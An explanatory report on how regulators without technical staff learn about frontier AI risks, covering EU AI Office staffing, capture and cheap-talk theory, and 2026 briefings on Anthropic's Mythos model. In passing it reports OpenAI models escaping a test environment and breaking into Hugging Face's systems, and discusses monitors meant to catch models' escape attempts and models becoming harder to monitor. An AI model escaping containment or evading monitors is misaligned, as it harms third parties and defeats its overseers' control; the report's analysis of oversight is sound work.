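# How knowledge of frontier AI risks reaches regulators who lack in-house technical expertise

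## What regulators need to know about frontier AI and why many cannot find it out themselves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two kinds of public body deal with the risks. A regulator has legal powers over developers or over a sector, such as banking, that uses AI or can be harmed by it. A technical institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, tests and studies models for a government but usually has no power to enforce rules.

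Developers know the most about their own models, and some technical institutes, universities and specialist testing firms also know a lot. Regulators usually know much less. Many have no staff who can judge a technical claim about an advanced model, so they depend on donor-funded training, international panels, specialists who join them for a year or two, and what developers tell them.

### Legal power and technical skill

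Legal power over AI and technical expertise in it often belong to different organisations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 144 public bodies with some bearing on AI. Governments created only 31 of them for the purpose, and just four of those have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill. The other 113 are older than AI governance, and 29 of them have no formal AI mandate. Outside the EU and the Emirates, then, any enforcement in these places falls to bodies that governments staffed for some other job. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, some 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but no British law comparable to the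 EU's backed their work.

The EU AI Office is the clearest case of a regulator with real power over developers. This part of the European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate a model directly (with access to source code if necessary), and order a developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

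In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been recently, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Suppose a developer replies that its monitoring software catches 98% (an invented figure) of a model's attempts to leave its test environment. Whether that is reassuring depends on who designed the attempts, how hard they tried to hide them, whether the model could tell it was in a test, and whether the engineers tuned the monitor on the same cases they used to score it. The law can force the developer to answer questions and can punish false answers, but an official who does not know to ask these questions can do little with the figure.

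Three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made much the same complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations, for instance on computing power and evaluation results.

### Three kinds of knowledge

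It helps to separate what a regulator might be missing, because the remedies differ.

Some of what regulators need to know is already published. Researchers, institutes and developers have written about what models can do, how they fail and which safeguards work. Anyone can read these findings, and reports and courses convey them well. But there are many of them, and a finding about last year's models may be wrong about this year's.

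Regulators also need confidential facts about particular models, such as how much computing power went into training a model, the results of unpublished tests, how many employees can copy it, or what went wrong with it last month. Public reports and courses don't cover these facts. A regulator learns them when the developer discloses them, voluntarily or under order, or when the regulator gets access to the model and examines it. A specialist who used to work for a developer may know a few of them, but usually has a duty to keep them confidential.

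The last kind is the practised skill of judging a test result. The European Commission's recruitment call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), shows its range. The technical specialists the Commission wants include people who have done model evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), who know interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and who understand how to protect a model from theft or its training data from tampering. People mostly learn these things by running tests and getting some of them wrong. A report can describe the skill, much as a textbook can describe how to read an X-ray, and a course with practical exercises can begin to teach it. But an office can acquire it only through a person who has it, and loses most of it when that person leaves.

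Regulators need both technical expertise and access to developers' confidential documents and models. A regulator with every document but no staff who can interpret them still cannot understand the risks, and neither can a skilled evaluator without access to the model.

### How large the gap is

Financial regulators supply some of the few broad figures. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, April 2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities, 352 financial firms and 146 AI vendors. Only 20% of the authorities reported advanced use of AI, compared with 40% of the firms, and 48% of the authorities were still exploring AI or had not engaged with it. When asked what held them back, 48% named a lack of AI training and capacity building, and 47% named a lack of talent.

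These numbers measure whether an authority uses AI in its own work, not whether it can judge a model. A supervisor could run a chatbot over bank filings every day and still be unable to interpret a cyber-attack evaluation. Part of the lag may also have an innocent explanation. National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds* relays the researchers' view that firms in competitive markets have stronger reasons to adopt AI quickly.

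A Reuters story carried by The Standard reports that only 24% of the authorities collect data on how the industry they supervise uses AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. An authority that does not know which of its banks rely on which model can hardly begin to ask about that model's faults. Indifference does not seem to be the reason, since 59% of authorities in the same survey put operational and cyber resilience among the top risks of AI, compared with 46% of firms and 32% of vendors, who have more information about the systems they sell.

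The AI Office is far better off than most of these authorities but still thinly staffed for its duties, of which Transformer counted well over a hundred. Its total headcount overstates its capacity for enforcement. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good", but enforcement falls mainly on two, the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. In 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in AI safety, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. *EU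 Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives a total of 71 for the two enforcement units.

In a study that Christoph cites, Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier asked for 200 in the two units. Neither number appears to rest on a settled method, and Pour Demain is not a neutral source because it campaigns for fuller enforcement.

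The Commission's plans fall short of both. Its July 2026 call offers about 40 contract posts during 2027, and only if the budget allows. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote of 38 additional people, who may or may not be hired through the same call. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Some of the new staff will be lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, since only one of the call's four job profiles is technical.

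The Act also leaves much of the work to national authorities, which are less evenly prepared. Most EU countries were still working out how to enforce the law in March 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, and France planned to divide the task among 14 separate bodies. It seems unlikely that each will employ its own model evaluators. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, the shortage of expertise is worst for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction.

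### Why regulators do not simply hire

Pay is the obvious reason many regulators lack technical experts. In 2025, Transformer found the AI Office advertising lightly taxed salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told the site that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. The Commission's fixed pay scales leave little room to raise them for one scarce profession.

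Hiring rules probably do as much damage. Applicants to the AI Office must hold EU citizenship, know a second EU language and pass the EU's standard selection test. Transformer's interviewees also described unwritten pressure to balance nationalities and a process so slow that candidates take other jobs while they wait. In September 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Virkkunen's later figure of "more than 140" suggests it missed that target. The 2027 posts start with one-year contracts and end after six years at most, so the Office will lose even specialists who want to stay.

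Britain's institute shows that some of this is a matter of choice. It pays more than normal civil-service rates, accepts people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025. It presumably does not match the seven-figure packages either, so pay alone is a weak explanation for the difference. But the comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office. As Uuk pointed out to Transformer, the institute's staff can spend their whole day on advanced models because they have no law to administer.

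Hiring experts does not solve the problem of secrecy. Until August 2026, even the AI Office could only ask developers for information informally, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Regulators elsewhere mostly lack any such power. Secrecy also weakens evaluators' skills, because they keep their judgement current by working on current models, and the most advanced ones may still be inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

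The pace of AI development makes these problems worse. The Times reporters concluded from more than 20 interviews that AI has opened one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and policy on it. For example, the Cambridge researchers collected answers to their financial survey between October 2025 and January 2026. In April, the month they published, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that cybersecurity experts saw as a serious problem for banks' older computer systems, and Reuters soon asked whether the authorities in the survey could cope with it. The AI Office's duties are changing too. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, expanded the Office's enforcement powers. That was six days before those powers began to apply, and months before any of the 2027 recruits could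 start.

### Four channels and a way to judge them

Regulators that cannot build this knowledge themselves get it from outside by four main routes:

- Fellowships and secondments. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term placement of a specialist in a public office, often with outside money; a secondment is a temporary loan of staff from one organisation to another.
- Donor-funded capacity building: training, advice or institutional support meant to leave an authority more able to do its job by itself.
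- Transnational expert bodies, which gather specialists from several countries to assess evidence or advise. One is the EU's Scientific Panel, to which the Commission appointed 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).
- Direct reports from developers, which can carry confidential facts but also bring a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to depend on the facts or the outlook of the firms it regulates.

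All four can involve a lot of activity but achieve little, so it matters what an evaluator has measured. Evaluators still use a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick, an American scholar of workplace training, proposed in 1959. Its four levels are reaction, learning, behaviour and results.

If a regulator sends twenty of its staff on a three-day course about model evaluations, the organisers can measure reaction by asking whether the staff liked the course and found it relevant. Learning means that the staff know or can do something new. A test before and after the course would show whether they can now explain why a monitor's score is worthless if its makers tuned it on the test cases. Behaviour is whether they use what they learned at work. Six months later, when a developer's letter reports a score of 98%, they might write back to ask how the engineers chose the test cases. Results concern the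 regulator's purpose. The course achieves them if the question exposes a weak safeguard, the developer repairs it, and people are safer than they would otherwise have been.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. People can enjoy a course without learning anything, or learn things that their managers give them no time to use. The higher levels are also harder to measure. A questionnaire on the last afternoon is enough to measure the first, but measuring the fourth requires judging what would have happened without the course, ideally by comparing participants with similar staff who did not take it.

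Kirkpatrick meant his levels for training, but they also apply to the other channels. Whether officials praise an expert panel's report, understand it, use it in a decision, and make a better decision because of it are four separate findings. Evidence about any channel therefore counts only for the level that was measured, not for any higher one. A count of fellows placed or officials trained does not show even the first.

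## Theory: how experts influence officials who cannot check what they are told

An official who cannot judge a technical claim still has to decide what to do about it. Political scientists who study expert advice have mostly asked how specialists get officials to see a problem their way. Economists have tended to ask how much an official should believe an adviser who has a stake in the decision. Both lines of work are decades older than frontier AI, and they lead to different expectations about fellows, courses, expert panels and developers' reports.

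### Epistemic communities

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of how experts persuade. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, asked how governments work out what they want when they do not understand the problem in front of them. Often, Haas argued, they learn it from an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Members may come from several disciplines, but they share:

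- values, which give them a reason to act on the problem at all;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and how different policies would affect it;
- tests of validity, meaning agreed standards for weighing evidence;
- a policy aim, which they pursue because they think it will make people better off.

An epistemic community is a narrower group than "the experts". Economists as a whole share methods but no cause, so Haas counts them as a profession, while Keynesian economists could be an epistemic community. Lobbies have values and a cause but no shared understanding of how the problem works. If evidence undermined an epistemic community's causal beliefs, Haas would expect its members to withdraw from the debate, whereas a lobby would carry on. By this standard, people who use the same tests for dangerous abilities in AI models form an epistemic community only if they also agree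 on how those abilities lead to harm and what governments should do about it.

In Haas's account, uncertainty leads to interpretation, which leads to institutionalisation. Uncertainty often follows a crisis. In an ordinary dispute, a minister knows who the allies are and which procedures apply, but a shock can make both unclear. A leader who cannot tell which policy is in the government's interest then has a reason to ask specialists.

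The specialists then interpret the problem by explaining how a process works, how it connects with other problems, and what is likely to happen if officials act or do nothing. They may also dismiss some options as unworkable, which leaves officials to choose from a shorter list.

Institutionalisation happens when members of the community take posts in ministries, regulators and the secretariats of international organisations. Their ideas then become part of how the office works, and Haas expects those ideas to last until another crisis casts doubt on the advice. Suppose a government asks a few evaluators why an AI model broke out of its test environment, and the regulator hires two of them to write its testing rules. Ten years later, companies still run the tests those two chose, though both have left. A funder can use a fellowship to attempt this last step deliberately, by placing a specialist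 in an office before a crisis has made officials ask for one.

Haas concluded that a network of experts can shape the form of a policy, but that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far governments follow it. Earlier studies of science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry's study of economic planning after the Second World War suggested that agreement among experts mattered only in areas away from the main political fights. Leaders may also ask for advice to justify something they already want to do, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Haas adds that experts invited for such reasons sometimes push the policy in a direction the leaders did not intend.

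Haas set out to explain experts' influence rather than their accuracy, and he accepted that a community of experts can agree on something false. Even clear evidence that experts changed a regulator's mind would therefore not show that the regulator now understands the risk better.

### Cohesion, and experts who are not scientists

Mai'a Cross argues in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that researchers had read Haas too narrowly. They had mostly studied scientists and treated an epistemic community as something that either exists or doesn't. Cross thinks communities vary in strength, and that more cohesive ones are more likely to get the policies they want. She proposes judging cohesion by how members are selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, the professional norms they share, and how far they have a common culture.

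Diplomats, judges, bankers and military officers can qualify too, because she thinks professionalism holds a community together more than science does. Members may also work inside government. One of her examples is a group of senior military officials from EU countries. When their governments give them firm instructions that clash with the group's consensus, they often skip the meeting and send deputies to read the instructions out.

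Cross also doubts that experts need a crisis to influence policy. She argues that uncertainty is more or less permanent in international affairs, so expert communities can work on policy all the time, and that a group may need to establish itself before a crisis to be heard during one. This is encouraging for funders of fellowships or training in quiet years. But Cross offers the link between a community's cohesion and its influence as a hypothesis for others to test, and most of the earlier research she reviews is single case studies.

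That research suggests experts have the most influence when they reach the top decision makers, shape the early debate, have numbers that people respect, and study natural rather than social systems. AI risk meets only some of these conditions. Evaluators produce plenty of numbers, but the system they study is partly social, because how much harm a model does also depends on how people use it.

Authors also often use the term "epistemic community" loosely, for any group of experts who give advice. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cite Haas's article, but very few that identify a community by the beliefs its members share. A panel of distinguished AI researchers should therefore not be called an epistemic community until someone has checked whether its members share such beliefs.

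Experts sometimes disagree with one another. Dunlop's studies of growth hormones for cattle and of rbST, a drug that raises milk yields, found that expert communities in the EU and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and that governments used these interpretations to justify opposite policies. She also cites a survey of nuclear scientists in which political values and national context affected the policies they preferred. An official without technical training who hears from two such groups has to choose between them on grounds other than the evidence, such as reputation or convenience.

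### When advice serves the adviser

In Haas's theory, experts want to improve human welfare. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics Cross replies to, asked whether they might instead be pursuing their own careers or reflecting the culture and interests of their home countries. This suspicion is stronger when the adviser is the company the officials supervise.

*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, defines regulatory capture as the process by which special interests shape state action to serve private goals. Some capture relies on material rewards, such as campaign donations or the promise of a job. Two subtler forms matter more for a regulator that lacks expertise.

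Information capture occurs when a regulator depends on facts chosen and supplied by those it regulates. A company can cause this without saying anything false. For example, a developer that has run forty tests might send the regulator only the twelve reassuring ones, or send all forty in 9,000 pages a week before the deadline. One of Von Knebel's examples is Boeing, which won the right to certify much of its own work. In his view, this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters because critical faults went unnoticed.

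Cultural capture occurs when regulators adopt the outlook of the people they regulate or learn from. It works through identity (officials see the company's engineers as people like themselves), status (they defer to impressive people) and relationships (they don't want to let colleagues down). A captured official may have all of a developer's test results and still interpret the ambiguous ones as the developer would. Independent testing is a good remedy for information capture but does much less to prevent cultural capture. The outlook can also come from outside industry. For example, officials who all took the same donor-funded course could absorb the donor's view of which risks matter.

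Cultural capture can look just like the last step in Haas's sequence, because in both cases officials come to think like the experts around them. Whether they have learned or been captured depends on whether their new beliefs are sound and whose interests those beliefs serve, both of which are hard for an outsider to establish.

Von Knebel compares several ways for a regulator to get knowledge from outside, four of which appear below.

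| Mechanism | What it offers | What it risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed | Hands-on experience of new technology | Favouring the companies that take part; losing the knowledge when the programme ends |
| Secondment | Expertise inside the office | Staff who think about their next employer; public distrust |
| Expert panel | Several disciplines, quickly and cheaply | Too many members from industry; advice that officials ignore |
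| Public consultation | Practical information from many sides; public trust | Detailed submissions from rich companies; industry groups posing as citizens |

Most of the evidence behind this comparison comes from outside AI, and the evidence on secondments is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which would reward competence over leniency. But there is also evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry during their final year in office. These findings can both be true if regulators build a reputation by being tough early on, then become less tough at the end because of a job offer. In that case, the length of a placement and what the person does afterwards should matter more than whether they came from industry.

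The best AI example of how a panel's membership might tilt its advice is the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. Its guidelines won praise around the world, but the group had removed proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and critics accused it of "ethics washing". The case does not show what a more balanced group would have written.

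Consultations at least let outsiders see who was heard. Peru's communications and energy regulators publish the comments they receive on draft rules, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

Von Knebel recommends using several mechanisms together, so that no single source dominates, and making officials wait at least two years before they join companies they used to oversee. He also warns that outside expertise can make a regulator more dependent if its staff learn nothing lasting from it. The regulators with the most to learn are also the least able to run a sandbox, because one can cost a six-figure sum and needs staff who can work closely with each company.

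### How much unverifiable advice can convey

Capture theory explains why a regulator should be wary of what a developer says, but not how wary. A regulator who ignored all of it would lose useful information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave economists the standard way to work out how much information still gets through. In its model, a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who can't check it and then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself has no direct effect on either side's payoff.

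Suppose the sender is a developer and the receiver is a regulator. An AI model's safety is a number *s* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows *s*. The regulator chooses how much permission to give, from 0 (a ban) to 1 (unrestricted release), and wants permission to equal *s*. The developer wants it to equal *s* + *b*, where *b* is the developer's bias. Both sides know *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the permission given and the permission it wanted.

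If the bias *b* were 0.05 and the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose model has a safety of 0.40 would report 0.45. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the developer would report 0.50 instead. Because each correction leads to more exaggeration, exact figures cannot remain credible, however small the bias.

Vague statements can. Suppose the developer can only call its model "low", "medium" or "high", and the regulator responds to each word with the permission that is right on average:

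| Statement | True safety | Permission given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The developer at 0.40 wants permission of 0.45. Saying "medium" gets it 0.30, which is 0.15 too little, and saying "high" gets it 0.73, which is 0.28 too much. It therefore prefers to say "medium", which is the truth, because the only exaggeration available would leave it further from the permission it wants.

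Each cut-off is the true safety level, *s*, at which a developer is indifferent between two adjacent statements. The developer's preferred permission there, *s* + *b*, lies halfway between the two permissions on offer, so the higher one is 2*b* further from *s* than the lower one is. Each permission sits in the middle of its interval, so each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *b* = 0.05, the intervals have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53.

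For *N* statements the lengths have to add up to 1, which makes the shortest interval 1/*N* − 2(*N* − 1)*b*. It has to be longer than zero, so the largest possible number of credible statements is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

When *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three statements and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. The *i*-th cut-off is *i*/*N* + 2*bi*(*i* − *N*), which gives 0.133 and 0.467. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) derives the formula in the same way. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) reports that two statements require a bias below 1/4, three below 1/12, and four below 1/24. At a bias of 0.25 or more, advice carries no information. Every developer would say "high" if doing so got it more permission, so the regulator ignores the word and sets permission at 0.5.

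Claims of high safety are the least precise because developers have a reason to overstate their models' safety but none to understate it. The regulator can therefore take a claim of "low" safety almost literally. But every developer that can plausibly claim "high" does so, so that claim covers more than half of all possible models. In practice, a regulator should learn more from a developer's detailed admission of a fault than from a general assurance that its safeguards are strong.

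Even so, three vague words can reduce the regulator's average squared error by roughly four-fifths, from about 0.083 without advice to about 0.016. This is the best case, though. There is always another possible outcome, in which the regulator ignores everything the developer says and the developer therefore has no reason to speak carefully.

Vagueness also hurts the developer. Before it knows how safe its model will be, its expected loss is about 0.018. If the regulator could see the true value, it would always permit exactly 0.05 less than the developer wanted, and the developer's loss would be only 0.0025. So a developer with a modest bias has a selfish reason to want a regulator that can check its claims.

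### What changes when the regulator can check

Economists often contrast cheap talk with games in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. The main result is that the receiver infers from the sender's silence that the withheld information is unfavorable to the sender.

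Suppose four developers have models with safety scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each wants as much permission as possible and can prove its score if it chooses. If all four keep quiet, the regulator assumes the average, 0.5. The two best developers score higher than that, so they publish. The regulator now knows that a silent developer has 0.2 or 0.4 and assumes 0.3, which gives the developer at 0.4 a reason to publish as well. Only the developer at 0.2 stays silent, so the regulator can infer its score.

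The reasoning depends on the regulator knowing that the evidence exists. If a developer might never have run a test, its silence could be innocent, so the regulator cannot tell a silent developer with bad results from one with no results. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, finds that a listener draws harsher conclusions from incomplete disclosure when the listener expects the sender to hold more evidence. This is an argument for compulsory testing even where publication remains voluntary, since everyone then knows that a result exists.

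It also shows why technical staff matter even before they examine anything. A monitor's score of 98%, even if genuine, is still cheap talk to an office that cannot interpret it. With one good evaluator on staff, the office can insist on the details and treat missing ones as a bad sign.

Many real cases fall between the two games. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer can lie to the AI Office but risks punishment. How strongly this deters lying depends on how likely the regulator's staff are to detect it.

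### Asking a second adviser

A regulator that can't check a claim could ask a second expert. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied this in *A model of expertise* (2001), where a decision maker consults two experts in turn. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposite biases, allowing rebuttals can lead the experts to reveal everything they know.

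If the game is a fair guide, a regulator learns hardly more from three developers who all want lenient rules than from one. It learns more from a developer and a campaign group that wants stricter rules. Lu (2017) finds, however, that when each adviser might observe the facts with slight errors, the regulator can no longer learn everything, although it still does best with advisers whose biases are small and opposite. Two advisers who are both far from the regulator's own position may give it no useful information.

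Safety also has more than one dimension. A model might be well protected against theft but still help someone build a weapon. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 2002) proves that when there are several dimensions and several experts, a decision-maker can learn everything the experts know in cases where a single dimension would prevent it. Roughly, an adviser who wants a lenient verdict overall may still agree with the regulator about which of two dangers is worse, and the regulator can believe the adviser on that point.

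### Where the game does not fit real agencies

The game assumes that the developer knows how safe its model is, but developers of frontier AI often don't. OpenAI, for example, presumably did not expect its models to break into Hugging Face. When a developer is sincere but wrong, someone has to do more research to find the truth, because neither a second adviser nor a fine for lying will reveal it.

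In the game, the regulator knows the developer's bias and corrects for it perfectly. Real officials have to guess at the bias, and cultural capture would make them underestimate it. The game also has only one round, but real officials deal with the same few companies for years. A developer may therefore tell the truth about a small fault today so that officials believe it about a large one later.

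Perhaps the game's most serious problem is that it treats slightly too much permission as no worse than slightly too little. If the regulator let the developer decide, permission would be 0.05 too high every time, for an average squared error of 0.0025, far below the 0.016 the regulator achieves by listening sceptically. Letting the developer decide also beats ignoring the developer as long as the bias is below about 0.29. Taken literally, these results support self-regulation, but that conclusion would no longer follow if a small excess could occasionally lead to a catastrophe.

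Finally, a real regulator cannot always choose the permission it thinks right, because it may lack the legal power or a minister may overrule it. Haas's point about power applies here too, and better advice does not remove either obstacle.

### What each account predicts

Haas's theory predicts that officials will turn to experts mainly after shocks, and that policy will then move towards what the experts believe, including on points where officials previously wanted something else. The change should last longer where experts took permanent posts than where they only visited, and be smaller where powerful interests stood to lose. Haas's test of influence is laborious. Researchers must identify the expert group's members and their beliefs, trace what they did, ask which other outcomes were plausible, and compare governments or organisations where they were active with those where they were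 not, before and after. Cross's version predicts that close-knit groups will have more influence than loose ones of equal expertise, with or without a crisis.

If officials use advice mostly as political cover, we would expect them to request it after they have decided, and to cite only the reports that support their decision.

Information capture predicts that a regulator's conclusions will reflect the views of whoever supplies its facts, and will change when an independent source appears. The effect should be strongest in offices with the fewest technical staff. Under cultural capture, new facts should make little difference. Officials' views should shift with the people they spend time with, for instance during a secondment or after a course, even when they have learned nothing new about the risk.

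The economists' games predict that developers will be vaguer about good news than about bad news when nobody can check what they say. They also predict that developers will disclose more, and more exactly, to regulators with competent staff or a known right to the test results. Adding another adviser from the same side should change little, while adding an opponent should help.

Several of these accounts predict that officials will come to agree with experts, so agreement alone cannot show which account is right. Advice that goes against the adviser's interest is better evidence. Haas's account predicts that experts will sometimes say the danger is smaller than they thought, even if they lose funding or attention as a result. A self-interested adviser would do so only when someone is able to check.

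## Case records: what developers told regulators directly in 2026

In 2026, developers told many regulators about frontier AI risks late or not at all. Economists' models of advice usually leave out this problem because they start with an adviser and an official who are already talking. Public records show how some knowledge of these risks passed from companies to authorities. They cover Anthropic's warnings about one model's hacking ability, the incident reports that a new California law requires, and two developers' discovery of weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

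### Claude Mythos Preview and the financial regulators

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working attacks. In internal tests, it succeeded at the first attempt in more than 83% of cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. Banks everywhere run these operating systems and browsers, so the announcement concerned bank supervisors worldwide.

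Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It set up a programme, Project Glasswing, to control who could run the model and against which systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws* reports that about 40 organisations had access, while The Next Web reports 40 to 50. The members The Next Web names are all American: Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and one bank, JPMorgan Chase. At this point most financial authorities had only the announcement, while Anthropic and its partners had first-hand knowledge of what the model could do.

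Andrew Bailey also seems to have heard the news about Anthropic when the public did, even though he runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments created after the 2008 crisis to watch for financial risks that cross borders. In a speech at Columbia University on 15 April, he described waking up, he thought the previous Friday, to learn that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". The remark was informal, and he may have had some private warning.

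The FSB took up the matter that week, while officials were in Washington for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank meetings. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* describes concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had so little access to the model. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks, said the board would gather what its members knew and share it, "so that everybody is working with the right information". The FSB acted quickly, but it could only share what some member already knew, and if most members had read only the announcement, they would have had little to add to it.

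National authorities meanwhile made their own arrangements. UK banks received a briefing on Mythos within days of Bailey's speech, and the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called in the heads of large American banks. Australia's securities regulator began monitoring the matter in early May. Euro-area finance ministers asked for access, and by mid-May some of Japan's largest banks had access to the model. Some banks were therefore better informed than their supervisors. JPMorgan's engineers could run Mythos, while a supervisor without access had to rely on descriptions from Anthropic or the banks, which each had their own interest in how the risk was presented.

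On 15 May, a month after Bailey's speech, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement to the companies they regulate. They judged that current frontier models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, and do so faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. They told boards to understand the risk, and companies to fix more flaws more quickly, keep track of outside suppliers and open-source software, and be ready to recover from an attack. They added in a closing note that none of this was meant to introduce new expectations. The authorities had mainly collected existing guidance, some of it from October 2025, and restated it with more urgency. They gave no test results to support their judgement, and most of their advice did not require knowledge of the flaws Mythos had found.

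The following Monday the Financial Times reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB's members at Bailey's request. The briefing would cover weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. The agreement to talk came about five weeks after the announcement. Neither side had answered Reuters' questions by that afternoon, and the date of the briefing was not public.

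Unlike an announcement, a briefing lets officials ask questions, but the company still chooses which facts to share. Anthropic probably shared less because of who was in the audience. The FSB's members include authorities from China as well as the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, and Anthropic was unlikely to describe an unrepaired flaw in front of all of them. The Next Web noted that supervisors without access wanted either the model itself or an equivalent arranged through regulators, and that the briefing would not settle this.

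Foreign supervisors' access to Mythos depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic. By the time of the Financial Times report, the White House had asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely for now. The US administration later limited it to US nationals for a time, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026).

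Bailey raised the matter with G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a two-page letter, which the FSB published on 31 August, about four and a half months after the Columbia speech. He called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system, and said many countries had no systems for managing the deployment of advanced models. Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (2026) reports that Bailey also asked financial and technology companies to prepare for attacks that disrupt many of them at once. The subject was new for these letters. According to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*, the previous two dealt with matters such as the Middle East conflict and private credit.

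The letter committed the FSB to very little. In its press release, the Financial Stability Board (2026) said it was looking at what steps it could take within its mandate and expertise. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that by October the FSB had completed a set of sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI. These deal mainly with how financial companies use AI rather than how attackers use it, and the FSB was already working on an AI report when Bailey asked for the briefing. The board brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and is in contact with about 70 more through regional groups. But for an authority in one of those 70, the August letter may well have added little to what its staff had read in April.

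### What California law makes developers report

Anthropic had no obligation to brief the FSB. California has tried to make some disclosure compulsory through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The Act's main duties began in January 2026.

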